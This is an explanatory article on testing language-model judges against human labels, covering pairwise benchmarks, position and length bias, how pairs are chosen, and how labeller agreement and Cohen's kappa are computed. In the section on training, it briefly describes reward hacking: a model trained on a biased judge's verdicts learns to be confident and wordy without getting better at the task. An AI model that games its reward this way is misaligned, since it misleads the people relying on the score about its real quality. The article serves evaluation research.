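# How language-model judges are tested against people: pairwise benchmarks, human labels and Cohen's kappa

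## What makes a language-model judge fair, and what does a benchmark test?

A language-model judge is a language model that assesses text written by other models or by people. Usually it reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Developers and researchers use judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures fail on questions that have many good answers. A judge is a reasonable substitute for people only if it decides roughly as they would. Researchers therefore test judges on pairs of answers that people have already labelled, and report how closely the judge's choices match the labels. Many report the percentage of pairs on which the two agree, and some add or substitute Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance.

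### From word overlap to model judges

The older measures compare words. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, both need a reference text, normally written by a person. BLEU is the share of the candidate's word sequences, usually one to four words long, that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for candidates that are too short. ROUGE-L, the best-known version of ROUGE, is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

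Scoring by word overlap is tolerable in translation, where two good versions of a sentence tend to share many words, but two good replies in a conversation may share none. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a speaker suggests seeing a movie. In the reference reply, the other speaker declines and proposes something more active. A chatbot instead accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but they share no words, so the chatbot's reply gets a BLEU score of zero.

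Word-overlap measures also match human ratings poorly across whole sets of replies. Liu and colleagues compared the two using a rank correlation, which is 1 when both sets of scores put the replies in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On Twitter conversations, the best version of BLEU reached 0.36. On technical-support chats, no measure had a correlation reliably different from zero, although the ratings from two halves of the human raters correlated at about 0.95. The raters largely agreed about which replies were good, but the word-overlap scores did not reflect their agreement. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), higher BLEU and ROUGE-L scores even went with lower human ratings.

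Asking people directly avoids these problems but costs more. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that it cost $30 for one person to label 80 pairs, spending about three minutes on each. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did the same work for $2. Human evaluation is also very hard to reproduce, as Chiang and Lee (2023) pointed out in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?*

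People began using language models for part of the judging in the spring of 2023. An early, much-copied example was LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a blog post of 30 March in which a university-based team introduced a chatbot of the same name. The team used GPT-4 to help devise 80 questions, put two chatbots' answers to each question into a single prompt, and had GPT-4 score both answers out of ten. Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" and noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics.

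More careful studies followed within months. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles and found a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, against 0.17 for ROUGE-L. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for "large language model"), and studied it systematically. They suggested it might work because developers often train chat models on human preferences, so a strong chat model has learned a good deal about which answers people like. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that language-model judges have become a standard way to evaluate open-ended text.

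### Comparing two answers, or scoring one

A developer can set up a judge in two main ways. In single-answer scoring, or pointwise judging, the judge reads one answer and scores it, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie.

One of the pairs that Zheng and colleagues printed shows what this involves. The prompt is a question about business etiquette in Japan. Answer A comes from GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and answer B from Vicuna-13B. Both are competent bulleted lists, and it is possible to make a case for any of the three verdicts:

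| Verdict | Letter the judge returns | A ground for it |
|---|---|---|
| First answer better | A | It adds advice on dress and on learning a few Japanese phrases |
| Second answer better | B | It adds advice on formal meetings, titles and indirect communication |
| Tie | C | Both cover greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining |

GPT-4 preferred whichever of these two answers came first. This is position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

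Single-answer scoring avoids order effects because the judge sees only one answer at a time. It also needs fewer judgments when there are many models to compare. Comparing every pair takes 15 judgments per question for six models and 190 for twenty, while single-answer scoring takes one per model. But Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may miss small differences between answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge is replaced with another model. Liu and colleagues found a related problem in *G-EVAL*. Their judge gave whole numbers, and on some tasks one number, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, dominated, so many answers tied. To fix this, they weighted each possible score by the probability the model assigned to it and added up the results. A judge that puts half its probability on 3 and half on 4 then gives 3.5.

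Scoring answers and comparing them can overlap. Wang and colleagues tested a prompt that shows the judge both answers and asks for a score for each. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores make a tie. Researchers can also have the judge score the two answers in separate prompts and then compare the scores, but the result may differ from that of a direct comparison. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that give inconsistent verdicts on the same two answers when the method changes. A good record at scoring single answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge will compare pairs well, so researchers have to test it on pairs.

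### Two senses of "fair"

When Wang and colleagues wrote that language models "are not fair evaluators", they meant that the order of the answers swayed the judge, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore it. Yang and colleagues use "fair" in much the same way, but with a longer list of things a judge should disregard: length, formatting, and which model wrote the answer.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, expressed the idea as a formula. For a pair it comes to this. Let Q₁ and Q₂ stand for how well each answer does what the prompt asks. The verdict of an ideal judge depends on nothing else:

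verdict = f(Q₁, Q₂)

The verdict of a real judge may also depend on irrelevant features of the answers, Z₁ and Z₂, such as a confident tone, and on the context C in which the judge reads them:

verdict = f(Q₁, Q₂, Z₁, Z₂, C)

A judge is biased if its verdicts change systematically with Z or C while Q₁ and Q₂ stay the same. Zhou and colleagues distinguish bias from error. Suppose one answer gives the square root of 36 as 6 and the other gives it as 7, with a false calculation attached. A judge that picks 7 because it misses the mistake has misjudged Q, but it isn't biased, because no irrelevant feature influenced its verdict.

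The hard part of this definition is deciding what counts as irrelevant. Answer order is clearly irrelevant, since swapping two answers changes neither of them. Length is harder to classify, because more detail usually takes more words. In their standard prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to consider depth and level of detail, and a few lines later tell it not to let length influence the evaluation. Someone who prefers a longer answer may be rewarding substance or padding, and the verdict alone isn't enough to tell which.

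The other sense of "fair" concerns social groups. In *With a Grain of SALT*, Arif, Khan and colleagues (2024) had models write CVs and career advice for people of different genders, religions and races, and used a judge to compare the results. They were concerned that the judge might favour one group, so they first removed explicit mentions of gender, religion and race from the texts. They also ran every pair in both orders to counter position bias, such as favouring whichever text comes first. They needed both precautions because a judge can have either bias without the other.

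The second sense of fairness fits only partly within the first. Zhou and colleagues include gender and race bias in their list of twelve biases, next to position and length bias, reasoning that a cue to someone's identity is one more feature with no bearing on the quality of an answer. This makes sense for the treatment of people who appear in a text. But it does not cover whose judgments a judge reproduces, a question that Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) raise in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* about subjective tasks such as rating offensiveness. If groups of raters disagree, a judge can match one group better than another without reacting to any identity cue in the text.

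*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that favour answers in English over answers in other languages. This preference is a bias in the first sense, because the language of an answer has no bearing on whether it is correct. It is also a matter of equal treatment, because it works against speakers of Swahili or Yoruba.

### The parts of a benchmark

A pairwise benchmark consists of a set of prompts, two answers to each prompt, a reference label for each pair, and a statistic that measures agreement. The reference label is the one the benchmark's builders treat as correct, often the majority choice of several people.

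Wang and colleagues' small benchmark has all of these in a simple form. The prompts are the 80 questions from the Vicuna blog post, and the answers come from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B. Three of the researchers independently labelled every pair as a win, a tie or a loss. They used the criteria in the judge's prompt (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail) and saw the answers in random order. The majority choice became the reference label. The researchers then ran each judge on the same pairs and compared its verdicts with these labels.

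They summarised the comparison with two numbers. The first is raw agreement, which they and many others call accuracy. It is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same label. The second is Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for the matches expected by chance.

These numbers measure how closely a judge's decisions match people's, which can differ from how often it picks the better answer. If most of the labellers overlook a factual mistake, the reference label is wrong, and a judge that catches the mistake loses a point.

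Measuring a judge's agreement with human labellers is also different from measuring its fairness, though the two are connected. Labellers who see the answers in random order have no consistent reason to favour the first, so a judge biased towards the first answer will disagree with them on many pairs where they preferred the second. This lowers its agreement score, but so does being weak at arithmetic, and the score doesn't separate the two causes. Researchers who want to measure position bias therefore run each pair in both orders, as well as checking the judge against human labels. Agreement also doesn't reveal an irrelevant preference that the judge and labellers share. If both like long answers, that can raise the judge's score.

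### Who relies on the result

Developers who rank models were among the first to use language-model judges. In June 2023 Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, added a score graded by GPT-4 to its public leaderboard, next to a rating computed from 42,000 human votes (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023). A ranking averages over many questions, so it can still be accurate if the judge makes scattered mistakes that do not favour any one model. A consistent bias is much more likely to distort the ranking, because a model with the favoured trait gains on question after question.

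A consistent bias in the judge does more damage in training. Builders of training data use the judge's verdicts, in place of some or all human preferences, to teach another model which answers to produce. If the judge favors confident or wordy answers, that model can learn to be confident and wordy without getting better at the task. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success. *G-EVAL* warned earlier that using a judge that prefers machine-written text as a training signal could lead models to reinforce their own habits.

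Researchers who replace human raters with a model rely on agreement figures most directly. In their study of CVs and career advice, Arif and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to judge the comparisons. Three computer scientists labelled 100 pairs for each of three tasks, and the team computed Cohen's kappa between the model's verdicts and the majority label. People checked only those pairs, so trust in the model's other verdicts depends on the kappa from that sample and on the assumption that the remaining pairs resemble it.

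## How are the pairs of answers chosen?

How closely a judge seems to agree with people depends a good deal on which pairs it judges. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human labellers on answers from six chatbots, leaving out ties. GPT-4 and the labellers agreed on roughly 70% of pairs when the two chatbots were about equally good, and on nearly all pairs when one was far better.

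The people who build a benchmark determine much of its difficulty when they choose the prompts, the models that answer them, the pairs of answers to keep, and the order in which the judge reads the two answers in each pair.

### Four benchmarks from 2023

Early benchmark builders chose their pairs in very different ways. Wang and colleagues made the simplest set by pairing ChatGPT's answers with Vicuna-13B's. Later papers call it FairEval, after its code repository. It has only 80 pairs, so each counts for 1.25 percentage points of raw agreement, and a few doubtful labels can noticeably change a judge's score. The set also doesn't test how well a judge handles other models' writing.

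In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) used five openly available models with about seven billion parameters each (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training). To keep the models similar, they tuned all five on the same data with the same settings. The prompts were instructions that people had written to evaluate an earlier project, self-instruct, and covered tasks from nearly a hundred apps and websites. Of the 999 pairs in the test set, labellers preferred the first answer in 422 and the second in 472, and called the other 105 ties.

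For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and maths. Each question has two turns. In one question, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six models answered all the questions, which gives 15 possible pairs of answers per question and 1,200 per turn.

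Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Wider and Deeper LLM Networks are Fairer LLM Evaluators*, objected that FairEval and MT-Bench had only 80 samples each and that PandaLM's prompts all came from one source, so they built a larger set called LLMEval². The first objection is only half right for MT-Bench, which has 80 questions but many more pairs of answers. Still, 1,200 pairs built on 80 questions are not 1,200 independent tests, because a judge that gets one maths question wrong may misjudge many of its 15 pairs.

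| Benchmark | Prompts | Who wrote the answers | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairEval | 80 Vicuna questions | ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B | 80 |
| PandaLM test set | Human-written instructions from self-instruct | LLaMA-7B, Bloom-7B, Cerebras-GPT-6.7B, OPT-7B, Pythia-6.9B | 999 |
| MT-Bench | 80 hand-written two-turn questions | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B, LLaMA-13B | 1,200 per turn |
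| LLMEval² | Samples from 15 existing datasets | Varies with the dataset | 2,553 |

Zhang and colleagues built their larger set by sampling from 15 existing datasets for training reward models, which score answers while another model is learning. They could reuse this data because it has the same format as a judge benchmark. The sample covers tasks from story writing to programming. The first answer is preferred in 1,050 pairs and the second in 1,021, and 482 pairs are ties.

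This cost little, but the labels come from 15 projects, each with its own instructions and standard for a good answer. One project's labellers may have cared most about harmlessness and another's about accuracy. A judge working from a single prompt can't match both standards, so its score will suffer for reasons unrelated to its ability. Zhang and colleagues describe every sample as annotated with human preferences. In their account of the construction, they don't specify whether people compared two answers directly in every dataset or whether some preferences were derived from something else, such as an answer key. The difference could matter for tasks like commonsense inference, which often have a standard answer.

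### What makes a pair hard

The prompt affects what kind of mistake the models are likely to make. Two competent models asked for a travel post will probably both write something usable, and the choice between them is largely a matter of taste. If they are asked a maths question, both may answer confidently when one is wrong, and the judge has to find the error. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct. They also found an elementary problem that GPT-4 could solve on its own but misjudged after reading other models' wrong answers.

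The gap in quality between the two answers probably matters more. In some MT-Bench pairs, one answer is much better than the other. In one example from the paper, a user asks for three ways that a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B, which wasn't trained as a chatbot, gives three nearly identical lines about the money supply. Vicuna-13B explains interest rates, inflation and employment. The better answer is easy to pick, and pairs like this are common when a set includes very weak models. On the coding questions, LLaMA-13B won 2% of its comparisons and GPT-4 won 56%.

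The mix of close and lopsided pairs can greatly affect a judge's raw agreement with people. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 70% of close pairs and 98% of lopsided ones. Its raw agreement is 84% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but about 92% on one where four fifths of the pairs are lopsided.

Choosing models of similar size makes close pairs more likely but doesn't guarantee them. In PandaLM's set, labellers comparing LLaMA-7B with Cerebras-GPT-6.7B preferred LLaMA's answer in 80 pairs and Cerebras-GPT's in 24, but Bloom-7B and Pythia-6.9B were almost level, with 47 wins to 49.

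Irrelevant factors, such as the order of the answers, can also sway a judge more easily when the answers are close in quality. When Wang and colleagues swapped the order, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 37 of 80 pairs from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, which were fairly well matched. With the much weaker Alpaca-13B in place of ChatGPT, it changed only 4 of 80, because the large difference in quality usually outweighed its preference for the first position. The difference helped much less when ChatGPT, a weaker judge, compared the Alpaca and Vicuna answers, and it changed its verdict on 42 of the 80 pairs.

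A benchmark made only of very close pairs would have a different problem, because people find them hard too. In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 each question twice, paired the two answers, and noted that even people sometimes couldn't tell them apart. If two answers don't really differ, the label is close to random and no judge can reliably match it.

Benchmark builders often discard pairs on which human labellers disagree. For the PandaLM set, Wang, Yu and colleagues started with about 2,500 pairs and dropped those on which their three labellers diverged strongly, which left 999. They argued that the discarded pairs needed extra knowledge or information that was hard to find. Dropping these pairs makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it means the set tests judges on pairs that people found fairly clear and leaves out many on which a judge would most likely struggle.

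### The balance of labels and the order of answers

Benchmark builders also have to watch how often each label occurs, because the more common a label is, the more agreement a judge can get by always giving it. A judge that always answered "second" would agree with 47% of PandaLM's labels and 40% of LLMEval²'s without reading the answers.

RewardBench is a collection of answer pairs for testing reward models. Each pair has a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, with no ties. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on 2,981 of these pairs. They report that the standard way of loading the data for this kind of test puts the chosen answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score. They shuffled the order separately for each pair so that a strong position bias no longer raises a judge's score on average.

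### Pairs with a known right answer

By 2024 some researchers doubted that human preferences were the right standard for hard questions. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argued in *JudgeBench* that people working under time pressure can't reliably check a difficult proof or a piece of code, and may choose the answer that looks more plausible or the longer one.

Tan and colleagues proposed that a judge apply three criteria in strict order: whether an answer follows the instruction, whether it is correct, and whether people would like its style. In their example, the question is what the capital of Spain is. The reply "1+1=2" is true but doesn't address the question, so it should lose to "Barcelona", which is wrong but is at least an attempt to answer it. If both answers address the question, the correct one should win even if it is badly written.

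Their benchmark, JudgeBench, concentrates on the second step. They began with difficult questions that already had an answer key or an automatic checker. They asked GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, to answer each question several times, and marked the answers. They discarded any question whose answers were all right or all wrong. For each remaining question, they paired a right answer with a wrong one.

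Of the 350 pairs, 154 are on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions with up to ten options each. The reasoning and mathematics questions come from LiveBench, and the coding problems come from LiveCodeBench.

Both answers in a pair come from one model by design. If a strong model wrote the right answer and a weak one the wrong answer, the mistake might be easy to spot. A judge could also rely on differences in style, or favour answers from its own model. A model that sometimes gets a question right and sometimes wrong will probably also find it hard to tell its two answers apart. The drawback is that the pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o, which wrote them, when it serves as the judge. A second JudgeBench set, described in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language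 Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), has 270 pairs written by Claude-3-class models, so researchers can check whether a result depends on which model wrote the answers.

Tan and colleagues found that the automatic checkers had marked some correct answers wrong because of their format. They had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each solution was right, and removed the cases where it disagreed with the checker.

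JudgeBench labels pairs by correctness, so a pair can be extremely hard and still have a reliable label. On a preference benchmark, the hardest pairs tend to be the ones people disagree about, which makes their labels unreliable. A judge can also do better than people on JudgeBench, because it gets credit for noticing an error that most people would miss.

This kind of test only works for questions with checkable answers, and it doesn't measure whether a judge can choose well between two correct answers, which is what many developers need. The labels also depend mostly on the final result, so a multiple-choice answer that reaches the right option by bad reasoning counts as correct. And a judge can do well by solving the problem itself and seeing which answer matches, so the score partly measures skill at maths, law or programming. Tan and colleagues suggest using JudgeBench to compare the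 underlying models as well.

Recent results suggest that spotting errors and predicting preferences are different abilities. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 93.5% on JudgeBench but only 59.0% on Arena-Expert, whose labels come from people's votes on expert-level prompts. Voters may well disagree with one another on such prompts, which could lower even a good judge's score. Still, a high score for spotting errors is a poor guide to how well a judge predicts preferences.

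Tan and colleagues describe RewardBench as a combination of earlier preference datasets and benchmarks covering chat, safety and reasoning, so some of its labels reflect which answer people preferred and others which answer was correct. Seven recent judges in *JudgeProfile* scored between 89% and 94% on its successor, RewardBench 2, which already leaves little room for higher scores.

### Pairs a judge may have seen before

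A benchmark is easier for a judge that was trained on its contents, a problem known as contamination. LLMEval² is especially prone to this because its pairs come from datasets built to train models on human preferences. Developers of chat models also use such data, and a model trained on one of the 15 sources may have learned some of the labels. Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests with GPT-3.5 as the judge. OpenAI hasn't published that model's training data, so outsiders can't check for overlap.

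The longer a benchmark is public, the more likely it is that models have trained on it. Zheng and colleagues released the MT-Bench questions and about 3,000 human votes in 2023, and later models may have trained on them. RewardBench includes material from MT-Bench, so training on that material could raise a judge's score on both.

Correctness benchmarks can leak into training data even more easily than preference benchmarks. A judge usually gains an unfair advantage on a preference benchmark only if it was trained on the pair and its label, but on JudgeBench, training on the original exam question and its answer may be enough. This is one reason Tan and colleagues used LiveBench, which adds new questions every month, and LiveCodeBench, which takes problems from programming contests. These sources helped when JudgeBench was new, but its 350 pairs have been public since 2024. Its largest category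 never had this protection because its questions come from MMLU-Pro, which is a fixed set.

The judge that Wang, Yu and colleagues trained had a milder version of the problem. It was trained on 300,000 comparisons between answers from the same five models that wrote the test answers. The test prompts were different, but the judge had already been trained on these models' style and typical mistakes. The researchers also tested it on legal and biomedical questions, with answers from Vicuna and Alpaca. For lack of time, they used GPT-4's verdicts as the labels there, so those results measure agreement with GPT-4 and only indirectly with people.

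### How a 2026 benchmark chooses its pairs

Benchmark builders now manage the difficulty of their pairs more openly. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a set of paired translations into Chinese, with 1,600 pairs from English and 1,600 from Russian. They took the source sentences from a 2023 translation competition. Six systems translated each sentence, ranging from a small open model, NLLB-200-1.3B, to GPT-4o and the commercial service DeepL. The researchers paired the translations of each sentence in all 15 possible ways, removed pairs of identical translations, and sampled evenly from the rest.

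Gao and colleagues made one exception, for NLLB, whose translations were so much worse in trial rounds that the labellers almost always rejected them. They kept some of these pairs to preserve a wide range of quality, but reduced the number so that easy cases would not dominate the set. MT-Bench had no such adjustment for LLaMA-13B.

They also recorded how hard each pair was for people. A pair counts as easy if all three labellers chose the same label and hard if only two did. They discarded the few pairs on which all three differed. For overall quality in the English set, 1,102 pairs were easy and 472 hard. Seven judges then compared the translations on qualities such as faithfulness to the source and fluency. On faithfulness, counting only pairs where people had a preference, the judges agreed with the majority label on an average of 57.6% of easy pairs and 43.4% of hard ones. On fluency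 the figures were 68.2% and 56.6%.

However, the hard pairs didn't consistently make judges more sensitive to order. GPT-4o changed its fluency verdicts more often on hard English pairs than on easy ones, but its style verdicts less often. This doesn't fit well with the 2023 finding that judges show more position bias on close pairs. The mismatch may be partly because the two studies measured closeness differently. Wang and colleagues compared a strong opponent with a weak one and looked at the gap between the answers' scores, while Gao and colleagues looked at whether people agreed. Two translations can differ a lot and still divide the labellers, for instance if one is more accurate and the other reads better.

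FiRE also shows that the balance of labels depends on what the labellers have to decide. They called 16% of pairs ties when deciding which English-to-Chinese translation was better overall, but 70% when judging consistency of style on almost the same set of pairs. Gao and colleagues therefore report results for ties separately from results for pairs with a clear preference, so that a judge's good score on one doesn't obscure a weakness on the other.

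### Old answers and new judges

The mistakes that a benchmark tests for depend on the models that wrote its answers. PandaLM's labellers were told to look for needless repetition, bad grammar and irrelevant text, which were common faults in small models of 2023. A judge that detects these faults may still miss a false step in a long, well-written argument, which is the sort of mistake a strong model is more likely to make. Even FiRE, published in 2026, uses translation systems from 2024 or earlier.

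Norman and colleagues' results show that an old set can do little to distinguish newer judges. On MT-Bench, three OpenAI models released between 2024 and 2026, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, had kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. On JudgeBench, their kappas were 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606. Across all 21 judges, the gap between best and worst was about four and a half times as wide on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench.

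Norman and colleagues attribute the crowding among modern judges to MT-Bench's preference-style labels, but its weak answers could also explain it. Their data can't separate the two explanations, because MT-Bench has preference labels and answers from early 2023, while JudgeBench has correctness labels and answers from a much stronger model. A fairer comparison would keep the labelling rules the same and change only the models that wrote the answers. The closest evidence comes from within MT-Bench, where GPT-4 agreed with people more often when the gap between the two models was larger. This supports the idea that unevenly matched pairs make a test easy, but it doesn't show how much of the crowding they explain.

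JudgeBench is also becoming too easy. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, but two years later the best judges scored above 90%. JudgeBench is easier to update than the others because most of its construction is automatic. Researchers can have a newer model answer harder questions and pair its right and wrong answers in the same way. To update MT-Bench or FiRE, they would have to pay people to label new pairs.

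## How do people label the pairs, and how far do they agree?

Most preference benchmarks collect their labels in roughly the same way. The builders choose labellers, write down the criteria and test the criteria on a small batch of pairs. In the main round, each labeller sees two answers in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them, and labels the pair without knowing the others' choices. The builders then combine the labels into one reference label, usually by majority vote.

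Few benchmarks follow every step, and they differ widely in who does the labelling and what happens when labellers disagree:

| Pairs | Labellers | Labels collected | When labellers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairEval | Three of the researchers | Three per pair | Majority vote |
| PandaLM test set | Three trained experts from an annotation company | Three per pair | Builders drop pairs with strong disagreement |
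| MT-Bench | 58 people, mostly graduate students | About 3,000 for 2,400 pairs | Builders keep every vote |
| Medical summaries (2025) | Four volunteer medical experts | Up to four per pair | Majority vote, with an even split counted as a tie |

### Choosing and instructing the labellers

The three FairEval labellers were AI researchers working on their own paper, and they spent about three minutes on each pair. Wang, Yu and colleagues hired people with no previous connection to the project to label pairs for PandaLM. Zheng and colleagues recruited their MT-Bench labellers from more than ten universities and paid each of them $20 to judge 20 questions, which they estimated at about $35 an hour. At that rate, a labeller spent less than two minutes on a question, including both turns of the conversation.

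Researchers who label their own data understand the task well, but they also know what they hope to find. MT-Bench gives a hint of how much this matters, because its authors also voted on some of the pairs. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the authors on 92% of first-turn votes and with the recruited labellers on 85%. On the second turn, the figures were 88% and 85%. The authors may have been more careful, but they also wrote GPT-4's instructions and may have judged the answers by similar standards.

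The labellers' expertise can matter more. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025) had GPT-4 compare summaries of medical questions, answers and conversations. Four medical experts labelled the same pairs, as did two people with no medical training, who chose each label together. On the three simpler datasets, the experts and non-experts agreed on only 38% of pairs. GPT-4 matched the non-experts on 64% and the experts' majority on 51%, so it would have looked a good deal better if the researchers had relied on the non-experts alone.

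Written criteria are meant to help labellers agree. Zheng and colleagues showed people nearly the same instructions as they gave GPT-4, which makes sense because people and a model can't be expected to agree if they are answering different questions. The instructions also asked people to use the tie button sparingly. PandaLM's labellers learned to consider clarity, conciseness, comprehensiveness, formality and whether the answer followed the instruction, as well as correctness.

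Even with a list like this, labellers have to decide which criteria matter more when they conflict, as conciseness and comprehensiveness often do. The medical experts had a written guideline with four criteria (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance), but their agreement was low, and Chen and colleagues concluded from this that the experts often interpreted the criteria differently.

A trial round can expose such problems before they affect the whole set. If two labellers keep disagreeing because one prefers detail and the other brevity, the builders can add a rule. Wang, Yu and colleagues ran a trial phase for PandaLM and removed some poor-quality labels afterwards. On MT-Bench, labellers could skip up to five questions if they weren't confident, and could see a reference solution for some maths and reasoning questions. The medical experts could also decline to label a pair that was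 ambiguous or outside their field. Skipping means people don't have to guess, but it tends to remove hard pairs.

### Keeping the labels independent

Benchmark builders hide the models' names so that reputation doesn't influence the labels. They also shuffle the answers because people, like language-model judges, can favour an answer for its position. Shuffling keeps this bias from consistently helping one model, though it doesn't remove the bias itself.

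Labellers should also work separately, because conferring makes them agree more often. MT-Bench departed from this by showing labellers GPT-4's explanation whenever their vote differed from GPT-4's, and asking whether it was reasonable. The labeller could then keep the vote, change it, or reject GPT-4's judgment as wrong. In describing the data collection, Zheng and colleagues don't specify whether their agreement figures use the original or the revised votes. Revised votes would raise GPT-4's agreement with people, and probably people's agreement with one another, because every change moved a vote towards GPT-4's.

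The simplest way to combine several people's labels is a majority vote. Suppose one answer is better and each of three labellers, working independently, picks it 80% of the time. The majority will then pick it about 90% of the time. This gain depends on the labellers making different mistakes. If all three pick the worse answer because they miss the same false statement, the majority will be wrong too.

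Adjudication, in which the labellers discuss the pairs they disagree on or a more senior person decides them, is slower than a vote. Discussion can reveal an error that only one labeller noticed and that a vote would have hidden, but it can also let the most confident person win. If the builders keep only the agreed label, as with the two non-experts in the medical study, nobody can later calculate how much the labellers agreed.

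Zheng and colleagues defined GPT-4's agreement with people as the chance that it matches a randomly chosen labeller on a randomly chosen question, which avoids the need for a single reference label. If three people vote A, A and B, a judge that answers A gets two thirds of a point and a judge that answers B gets one third, so the score reflects the disagreement between labellers.

### What the FairEval figures imply

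Wang and colleagues reported that the three FairEval labellers matched the majority label on 68.8%, 76.3% and 70.0% of the 80 pairs (55, 61 and 56 pairs). These figures average about 72%, but each labeller had a vote in the majority, which pushes them up. The published numbers are enough to estimate how often two labellers agreed with each other.

Let u be the number of pairs on which all three labellers agreed, t the number on which two agreed and one didn't, and s the number on which all three differed, with one win, one tie and one loss. Then

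u + t + s = 80

The three labellers matched the majority 55 + 61 + 56 = 172 times in all. A unanimous pair contributes three matches and a two-to-one split contributes two. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they labelled three-way splits. As long as the final label was a win, a tie or a loss, though, exactly one labeller had chosen it, so each of these pairs contributes one match:

3u + 2t + s = 172

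Subtracting twice the first equation from the second leaves u − s = 12. Unanimous pairs therefore outnumber three-way splits by exactly 12.

Agreement between two labellers follows from this. Three people can be compared two at a time in three ways, so 80 pairs give 240 comparisons. A unanimous pair supplies three agreements, a two-to-one split supplies one, and a three-way split none. Since t = 92 − 2u, the share of comparisons in which two labellers agreed is

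(3u + t) / 240 = (92 + u) / 240

The table doesn't fix u, but it does limit it:

| Three-way splits (s) | Unanimous (u) | Two-to-one splits (t) | Agreement between two labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 68 | 43% |
| 10 | 22 | 48 | 48% |
| 20 | 32 | 28 | 52% |
| 34 | 46 | 0 | 58% |

If there were no three-way splits, the labellers were unanimous on 12 of the 80 pairs, and any two of them agreed 43% of the time on average. The last row is the arithmetical limit and not very plausible, since it would mean that no pair split two to one. These figures are deduced from the published percentages. Wang and colleagues released a file of human judgments with their code, and counting the individual labels would show how often the labellers actually agreed.

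Including a labeller's own vote in the "majority" greatly increases how often the two match. If three people ignored the answers and chose win, tie or loss at random, any two of them would agree on a third of the pairs, but each would match the "majority" on 63% by the same method of counting. The real labellers' 72% is only nine percentage points higher.

Wang and colleagues' table also gives GPT-4 a score of about 53% with the standard prompt. Comparing this with the labellers' 72% makes GPT-4 look worse than it was, because each labeller's own label counted towards the majority and GPT-4's did not. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a study of automatically checked hospital discharge summaries, avoids this problem by comparing each of seven physicians with the majority of the other six. This is harder with three labellers, because the remaining two often disagree and leave no majority.

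The same effect shows up on MT-Bench. Counting ties, two labellers gave the same vote on 63% of first-turn comparisons and 67% of second-turn ones, while a labeller matched the majority 81% and 83% of the time. Almost all of this increase can come from the counting rule, so the higher figures add little information about human agreement. If each pair had two labellers, both would match the majority whenever they agreed. When they disagreed there would be no majority, and Zheng and colleagues give half credit in that case. Agreement of 63% would then become 63 + 37/2, or 81.5%, and 67% would become 83.5%.

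The MT-Bench labellers still agreed more often than the FairEval ones, however the table is read. This doesn't mean they were better labellers, because FairEval compared two fairly well-matched chatbots throughout, while MT-Bench included many pairs with one very weak answer, and its instructions discouraged ties. Without ties, two MT-Bench labellers agreed on 81% of first-turn comparisons and 82% of second-turn ones.

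### PandaLM's filter

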